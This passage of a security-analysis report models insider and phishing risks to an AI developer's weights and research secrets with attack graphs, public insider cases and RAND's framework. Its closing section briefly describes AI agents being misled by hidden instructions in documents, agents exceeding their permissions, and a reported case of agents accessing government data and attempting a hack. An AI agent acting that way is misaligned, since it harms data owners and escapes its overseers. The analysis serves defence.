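One result from Lorenz and Fritz shows how easily a badly specified question spoils an estimate. The panels had to estimate the ransom a victim pays, but the question didn't state that it meant only victims who pay. The background sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. Four of the five panelists in each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz added the missing condition, GPT-5.1's estimates came within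 6% of the human median. They found the error by reading the panelists' reasoning, which an analyst can do with any model's answer.

Using several language models is more informative than giving one model several personalities. In a comparison with a human study of ransomware, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between personalities on the same model and 4.8 points between models with the same personality. After the panelists saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between personalities shrank to 0.5 points, so a panel's final agreement is a poor guide to its accuracy.

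*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that nobody has yet shown such estimates of cyber risk to be accurate in absolute terms. It also describes using AI models to estimate the dangers of AI as circular. The evidence is even weaker for employee misconduct, because these tests covered hacking benchmarks, ransomware and ice sheets, and none dealt with how often people betray an employer.

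### An attacker who reacts

Better data wouldn't answer the main objection to giving deliberate acts a probability. The objection has three premises.

1. A probability describes a process that doesn't react to the people guarding against it.
2. Attackers and insiders choose what to do after seeing the defenses.
3. An attack graph gives that choice one fixed number.

If all three are true, the number misleads anyone who uses it to choose defenses.

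Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for machines, which don't deliberately evade inspection. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts between 1981 and 2008 to measure security with numbers. It found that many of their assumptions came from other fields and had little empirical support in security, and that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear". Adam Shostack replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, that the claim Verendel tested was too broad. He argued that nobody can represent "health" correctly with numbers either, but doctors measure many useful aspects of it, and something can be useful without being correct. His argument supports measuring the click rate in a phishing exercise more than it supports estimating a yearly probability of betrayal, which nobody has measured.

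Brown and Cox (2011) illustrate the second premise in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* with experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker responded to it. Insiders can easily behave this way because they know the defenses from their daily work. The premise is weakest for mass phishing, whose senders rarely study any one company.

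A Bayesian attack graph can understate risk if the probability of each attacker choice stays fixed after defences change. Suppose one attacker a year tries to steal a file, and that phishing succeeds with probability 0.30 and bribery with 0.10 (all figures are invented). In the past, 90% of attackers chose phishing and the rest chose bribery, so the yearly probability of theft is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28. The company then introduces a login that lowers the success probability of phishing to 0.02. If the graph still assumes that 90% of attackers choose phishing, its estimate of the yearly probability of theft falls to 0.028. If attackers notice the change and switch to bribery, the actual probability is 0.10.

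Past success rates can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox give this invented record of two types of attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A looks more dangerous in the last row only because the skilled attackers chose it. A defender who sees only that row would guard against A, and if the new defenses push everyone to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

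Even the probability of success given an attempt depends on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker waits for a day when success is likely, and so succeeds more often per attempt than a hasty attacker facing the same defenses.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a probability can describe a process that reacts, because all probabilities express what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox attribute this view to Ezell and colleagues. People do bet on elections and court verdicts, so it is normal to assign a probability to a choice. Brown and Cox answer that an attacker may know things that the analyst doesn't, in which case the analyst's careful thinking about the attacker can be "worse than useless". But their own example partly supports the reply. An attack would succeed with probability 0.3 on target A and 0.6 on target B, and the attacker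 may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from their numbers.

| Defender's choice | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

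Protecting B is best if the attacker can't investigate, and protecting both is best otherwise. Brown and Cox find the right answer in both cases by calculating probabilities for the attacker's choice. So an analyst can assign a probability to a choice, as long as they work out what the attacker will know when making it.

A second reply is to use adversarial risk analysis, in which the probability of the attacker's choice can change with the defense. David Rios Insua and others developed the method, and it has applications from piracy to cybersecurity, according to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020). The analyst takes the defender's side, expresses uncertainty about the attacker's goals and beliefs as probability distributions, and draws many possible attackers from them at random. A computer then finds each attacker's best action against a particular defense. The share of simulated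 attackers who choose an action is its probability under that defense. In a Bayesian attack graph, this dependence becomes an arrow from the defense to the attacker's choice. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) carries out the whole analysis in a Bayesian network.

As an invented example, suppose an engineer who has been offered a bribe steals only if the chance of success is above some personal threshold, and thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. If thefts succeed with probability 0.4, a quarter of these engineers try, and the probability of a successful theft is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. If better controls lower the chance of success to 0.3, only an eighth try, and the probability falls to 0.0375. A graph with a fixed probability of trying would predict 0.075. The engineers' reaction to the controls helps the company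 here, whereas the reaction in the earlier bribery example hurt it.

Joshi and colleagues apply the method to insiders. In their example, an organization chooses between software that detects unusual behavior, staff training with better information security, and random audits. The insider then chooses a small, medium or large attack. Their numbers below are on a scale where higher is better for the organization.

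| Defense | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Average, given how the insider reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection software | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 | −9.9 |
| Training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 | −7.6 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 | −56.8 |

The detection software is better than training against all three sizes of attack, so an analyst who used the same probabilities for the sizes under both defenses would choose the software. Joshi and colleagues recommend training because they expect the size of the attack to depend on the defense, with 80% of insiders responding to the software with a small attack and only 20% responding to training that way.

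The example's result depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes that a successful small theft does as much harm as a successful large one. Larger attacks are therefore better for the organization, since they fail more often and are easier to detect. With more realistic harms, the software might be the better choice. The example also gives no base rate for attacks because its insider always attacks, though the general model allows for an insider who does nothing.

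The method is demanding because the insider's decision depends partly on how they expect the organization to respond. The analyst has to guess that expectation, and this reasoning has no natural end. Rios Insua and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, acknowledge that their approach takes more analysis than standard ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that building reactions into a risk model greatly increases the number of uncertain inputs. They describe the alternative of keeping the model static and revising it often, and most of their workshop's participants agreed that important new evidence should trigger a revision.

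Brown and Cox prefer a third reply, that the analyst does not have to settle on one number. They collect all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows and choose the defense with the smallest worst-case loss. In the table of the two targets, protecting both lightly results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, while protecting B can result in 342,000. The weakness is that the worst case depends on how wide the analyst makes the range, and a wide enough range can justify almost any precaution.

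Ranges are also useful for the base rate. In the earlier example of 10 administrators and 190 engineers, a rate of 0.0005 per person gave a yearly probability of theft of 0.014. Rates from 0.0001 to 0.0015 give probabilities from 0.003 to 0.04. That range is too wide to report as a finding, but halving the number of engineers with access removes about a third of the insider risk at any of these rates.

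The last reply is that an attack graph doesn't need a probability of betrayal. "What if" models leave it out and start the attacker inside the network. Such a model still has to let the insider pick the best route, because assigning a fixed probability to the choice of route would raise the same problem again. It also can't be used to decide whether to spend money on defending against insiders or outsiders.

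For that decision the analyst needs only a rough idea of the base rate. Suppose outsiders steal the target with probability 0.01 a year, and the company can afford to halve either that risk or the risk from insiders. In the same example, the yearly risk from insiders is about 28 times the rate per person (10 × 0.9 + 190 × 0.1). The two risks are equal at a rate of 1 in 2,800 per person per year, so the company should deal with insiders first if it believes the rate is higher. A record of 2,000 person-years without an incident can't show whether it is, since that record is consistent with any rate up to about 1 in 670. But experts can judge whether the rate is above or below 1 in 2,800 more easily than they can estimate the rate itself.

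## Human routes to an AI developer's weights and research secrets

An AI developer keeps a model's weights in a few very large files and can restrict and monitor access to them. Its research secrets are in the memories, chat messages and meetings of hundreds of employees. Different people matter for the two targets, so each needs its own attack graph. None of the incidents described below involved a theft of weights, and nearly all depended on a person's actions.

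### Known cases and their status

On or about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Meetings there often dealt with unpublished research and product plans. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They allege that security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. The case has not gone to trial, and he is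 presumed innocent.

OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, Constantin reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). As of mid-October, the government had not alleged a motive or direction by a foreign state. Investigators had also allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag.

Later filings describe contacts abroad but still no instructions from a government. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture, and that he replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). Prosecutors haven't said what he might have wanted the recordings for. His lawyers say that he bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for his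 paternity leave.

In November prosecutors reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's coverage. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The defense says prosecutors admitted having no new evidence for the theory that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia.

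The dates affect how an analyst would draw the attack graph. If the recorder went into the room only on September 28, any recordings from earlier in the month came from another device or another place. The graph would then need several recording steps, and finding one device would block only one of them.

In October Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail. He also objected to an offer from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to pay the whole bond, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On November 24 Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. He held that a case limited to intercepting conversations didn't justify keeping Alfozan in jail, and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Jury selection is due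 to begin on January 20.

The only conviction among these cases is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing software to a personal cloud account. He had legitimate access, so he needed no exploit. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. An analyst can't classify that step as collusion or deception without knowing what the colleague believed.

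Ding copied files for about a year, and Google discovered the theft only around the end of 2023. A count of known insiders at the end of 2022 would have missed him, so even at a large company, a lack of known insiders is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems.

In a court filing, OpenAI also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased product to personal accounts, some of them on his last day (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers. The filing is part of a lawsuit in which Apple alleges that former Apple staff took hardware secrets to OpenAI. A trial is likely in October 2027.

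There is less public evidence of phishing against an AI developer's own staff. In *Influence and cyber operations: an update* (2024), OpenAI reported that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed employees' work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The company said its controls kept the messages out of work mailboxes, but those controls don't cover personal ones. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that attackers had deceived staff at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, and copied limited data about users of OpenAI's API.

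An intruder got some of OpenAI's research secrets in early 2023. The *New York Times* reported a year later that the intruder had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The article didn't include an explanation of how the intruder got in.

| Case | Status in December 2026 | What a graph of hosts and exploits lacks |
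|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI | Criminal charge, trial pending | An employee enters a room and records what other people say |
| Ding at Google | Conviction | An employee with access decides to copy files |
| Former OpenAI employee at Apple | Allegation in a civil case, which Apple denies | An employee who is about to leave decides to keep files |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff | OpenAI confirmed the attempt and says it blocked the messages to work addresses | An employee responds to a message, with one branch per channel |
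| Mixpanel | OpenAI confirmed the breach | A supplier's employee gives an attacker access |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Press report | Employees write down secrets where many colleagues can read them |

### How RAND treats people

Much of the discussion of weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published at RAND, an American research institute, in 2024. They list 38 attack methods in nine categories and judge how feasible each is for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading state agencies on their most important operations. They put social engineering under compromised credentials and list bribery, extortion and placing a spy as an employee separately, under human intelligence, which matches the division between a deceived employee and an insider.

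The feasibility ratings are close to the probability that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, so they don't estimate how often anyone tries. A list of attacks also doesn't show how they combine. Phishing a receptionist and misusing an engineer's login are separate entries, although the first may be useful only because it leads to the second.

Nevo and colleagues put insider threats in the third class of attacker, together with cybercrime syndicates. This classification fits an employee who acts alone, but a foreign intelligence service that recruits the same employee combines the employee's access with the resources of a higher class. An attack graph can represent this combination with an arrow from the service to the employee's decision.

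Their main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, hardening the interfaces through which people use the weights, and running an insider threat program. In an attack graph, limiting where the copies are kept removes routes, giving fewer people access lowers two probabilities, and an insider threat program should lower the chance that an insider succeeds.

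Developers have since adopted some of these controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which help because the weight files are large. But the company's policy at the time did not require this security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. In an attack graph, the standard covered paths where an outsider uses a stolen login much better than paths where the login's owner is the attacker.

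*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the arrest at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would help against someone like Ding, but they would have done less in the conference room, which Alfozan allegedly had no permission to enter.

### A graph for the weights

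Suppose that 20 employees, the weight-holders, can each request a copy of the weights, and that another weight-holder must approve every request. A capable attacker spends a year trying to steal the weights. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Foothold in the company's network through a software exploit | 0.05 |
| Foothold through phishing | 0.30 |
| Attacker uses a holder's login, given a foothold | 0.2 |
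| At least one holder is an insider | 0.01 |
| Second approval, given a stolen login | 0.1 |
| Second approval, given an insider | 0.3 |

The phishing figure covers usable access gained through any employee during the year. The 0.01 for insiders comes from 20 people at 0.0005 each. An insider gets the second approval more often than a thief because colleagues trust someone they know, and because the insider knows which colleagues approve requests without checking them.

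If the attacker uses only exploits, the probability of stealing the weights is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.10%. Adding phishing raises the probability of a foothold to $1-0.95\times0.70 = 0.335$. The probability that the attacker uses a holder's login is 0.335 × 0.2 = 0.067, and the probability of theft is 0.067 × 0.1 = 0.0067, or 0.67%.

In the graph, the insider is a second parent of the final node, "the attacker copies the weights". The fourth column gives that node's conditional probability table.

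| Holder's login stolen | Insider | Probability of this combination | Probability of theft, given the combination | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.0663 | 0.1 | 0.0066 |
| no | yes | 0.0093 | 0.3 | 0.0028 |
| yes | yes | 0.0007 | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| no | no | 0.9237 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.96%. A graph of hosts and exploits would have contained about a tenth of it. The third row uses 0.3 because an attacker with both an insider and a stolen login would make the request through the insider. A higher number there would hardly change the total because the combination is so rare.

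This figure is conditional on a capable attacker targeting the company. If the chance of that in a given year is 0.5, and insiders act only for such attackers, the yearly probability is 0.48%. If insiders also steal on their own initiative and look for a buyer afterwards, it is 0.63%. The analyst has to decide which case the insider figure covers.

The graph also needs a step after the approval if the developer limits outgoing data, because an attacker with an approved copy still has to get it out of the building or network. If the limit stops half of the approved thefts, the total falls from 0.96% to 0.48%. The risk then depends on a limit that security staff can test without knowing how loyal their colleagues are.

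### When the insider figure is a guess

The least certain input is the probability that the holders include an insider. The table varies it from 0.001, or one insider per 20,000 holders a year, to 0.03, the upper limit for a team of this size based on five years without an insider incident at a company with 400 employees. The last two columns show the results if better login protection cuts the chance of a foothold through phishing from 0.30 to 0.05.

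| Probability of an insider | Total | Share involving an insider | Total after the cut in phishing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.70% | 4% | 0.22% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.96% | 31% | 0.49% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 1.5% | 58% | 1.1% | 30% |

The total risk only about doubles when the insider figure rises thirtyfold, so a developer can be fairly confident about the size of the risk if the other assumptions hold. The developer can be much less confident about what to do, because the same protection against phishing removes two thirds of the risk in the first row and less than a third in the last.

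An investigator also couldn't use the insider share in the table to decide whom to suspect after a real theft. A stolen login may show up as a sign-in from a strange device, while an insider's request looks like ordinary work, so the thefts that stay unexplained probably include a larger share of insiders than the graph predicts.

The analyst can compare defenses by halving one input at a time, starting from the original total of 0.96%.

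| What the developer halves | New total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold through an exploit | 0.93% | 4% |
| Foothold through phishing | 0.68% | 29% |
| Use of a holder's login | 0.63% | 34% |
| Probability of an insider | 0.82% | 15% |
| Both probabilities of a second approval | 0.48% | 50% |

Halving the exploit probability would have halved the risk in the graph with exploits only, but it barely reduces the risk here, because an attacker who can't exploit the software can still phish somebody. The second approval matters most because every route passes through it. Without the two-person rule, the total risk would be 7.6%, about eight times higher. Relying on the second approval is also a weakness, because deadline pressure can raise both approval probabilities together, which raises the total.

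Halving phishing reduces the risk of theft more than halving the probability of an insider does, unless that probability is above about 0.019, or roughly one insider per 1,000 holders a year. If experts can't judge whether the company is above that threshold, the company should strengthen the second approval first, since that helps against both insiders and phishers.

Reducing the number of holders from 20 to 10 also helps, because it halves the chance that one of them is an insider and leaves the attacker with fewer logins worth stealing. If the chance of using a holder's login falls in proportion, from 0.2 to 0.1, the total drops from 0.96% to 0.48%. A graph with only the insider route would show less than a third of this benefit and so understate the value of RAND's advice to cut access. The proportional fall is an assumption, though. An attacker who needs only one login may find the easiest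 of ten almost as easy to steal as the easiest of twenty, particularly if the company removes the most careful people from the list.

Attackers may also switch to bribery, as in the earlier example of a company with a new login. If cutting the probability of phishing from 0.30 to 0.05 causes this switch and doubles the probability of an insider to 0.02, the total falls by 18% to 0.79%, instead of by 49% to 0.49%.

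Small yearly probabilities add up. At 0.96% a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 4.7% if the years are independent. A company that replaces its best model every few months may care less about the theft of older weights, since others have caught up with those models. Each model is the newest for only a few months, so the probability of theft in that period is lower, unless the attacker times the theft for the week when the new weights are most valuable.

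### Why research secrets are harder to protect

Suppose 300 people at the same company know research secrets that a competitor would pay for, and each leaks them in a given year with probability 0.0005, the same invented rate as for the weight-holders. If they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is

$$1-0.9995^{300}\approx 0.14$$

The risk to research secrets is more than fourteen times the risk to the weights, even though only the weights figure assumes a capable attacker. The larger number of people accounts for part of the gap, and the lack of a second approval accounts for the rest. Nobody can require a colleague to approve what a researcher says at dinner or in a job interview. A limit on outgoing data doesn't help either, because a secret, such as which training method failed, may fit in one sentence.

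The comparison exaggerates the difference in harm. A thief with the weights has a working model, while a leaker usually knows only part of the developer's methods, and competitors may be close to discovering the same thing. Putting "weights stolen" and "secret leaked" under one OR node called "loss of intellectual property" would be a mistake, because the node's probability would be about 15%, almost all of it from leaks, and a developer could no longer see how much protecting the weights helps.

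Dividing the secrets reduces the damage from a leak more than it reduces the chance of a leak. If the developer splits its work into ten projects and tells 30 different people about each, a particular project leaks with probability $1-0.9995^{30}$, or 1.5%, but the chance that at least one project leaks is still 14%. The graph therefore needs a separate target for each secret, and the developer has to decide which secrets justify slowing the work by keeping researchers apart.

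People outside the 300 who know a secret could also steal it. Someone with access to a room can plant a recorder there and capture what several honest people say, without knowing anything about the research. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes Alfozan as an engineer on a product team. If the allegations are true, he would not have been on a list of people permitted to attend the meetings.

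Anyone who can enter the building could take this route. Suppose there are 2,000 such people and each plants a recorder in a given year with probability 0.00002. The chance that at least one of them does so is then about 4%, which raises the total from 14% to 17%. The company can also defend against these steps by locking the room, searching it, and watching the cameras, which it can't do for a conversation in a restaurant. In the OpenAI case, staff found the device about two days after it was allegedly installed.

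Leaks, like collusion, may have a shared cause. Suppose a foreign service approaches the company's researchers in a given year with probability 0.1, each researcher then agrees with probability 0.005, and nobody leaks otherwise. Each researcher's average chance of leaking is still 0.0005 a year, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 14% with independent leaks to 8%. In a year when the service approaches them, it recruits 1.5 researchers on average. The shared cause is better for a company that wants to avoid any leak in most years, but worse for one that relies on keeping its projects separate, because two recruits may know different halves of the same method.

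Public cases provide a rough check on the invented rate of 0.0005. If AI developers have so far had 50,000 person-years of employees with valuable secrets (also an invented figure, since the real total isn't public), the conviction at Google alone gives a rate of 0.00002 per person per year. Adding the two unproven OpenAI cases gives 0.00006. At these rates, the chance of a leak among 300 people would be between 0.6% and 1.8% per year. The 0.0005 is right only if developers discover between 4% and 12% of leaks, which seems possible for conversations, which leave no log, but too low for copied files. An analyst should report the rate both with and without the unproven cases, since a court may reject them.

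Most of the knowledge that leaves a developer leaves legally. If a tenth of the 300 researchers change jobs in a year, 30 people take what they remember to their next employer, 200 times the example's average of 0.15 leaks. People who change jobs in this way aren't insiders. Many of them will keep their promises about confidential information, but they can't forget which experiments failed. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

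The graph should have separate nodes for employees leaving and employees betraying the company. The probability that someone leaves is close to 1, but how much of the secret a new employer can use is uncertain. If a secret loses its value within six months, the company may do better to delay telling employees than to investigate them.

### An AI agent with an employee's credentials

An analyst could model an AI agent that works under an employee's login as an account, a deceivable user or an insider, depending on where the harmful act starts. If a thief steals the agent's token, the agent is only an account, and the login step in the weights graph covers it. If somebody hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, the agent behaves like a phished employee, except that copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so a message that deceives one may deceive them all. If the agent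 exceeds its permissions when no outsider has stolen its token or deceived it, it belongs in the insider node. Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had accessed data from two US government agencies and tried to hack the website of a third. The graph needs only the probability that the agent misuses its access, per task or per year, so it can leave open whether the agent "knowingly" acts against anyone. The best default is to include all three routes, with the model version as a common cause of failures across agents. A developer should also not let one copy approve another's request for the weights, because the two-person rule would then depend on a single model.
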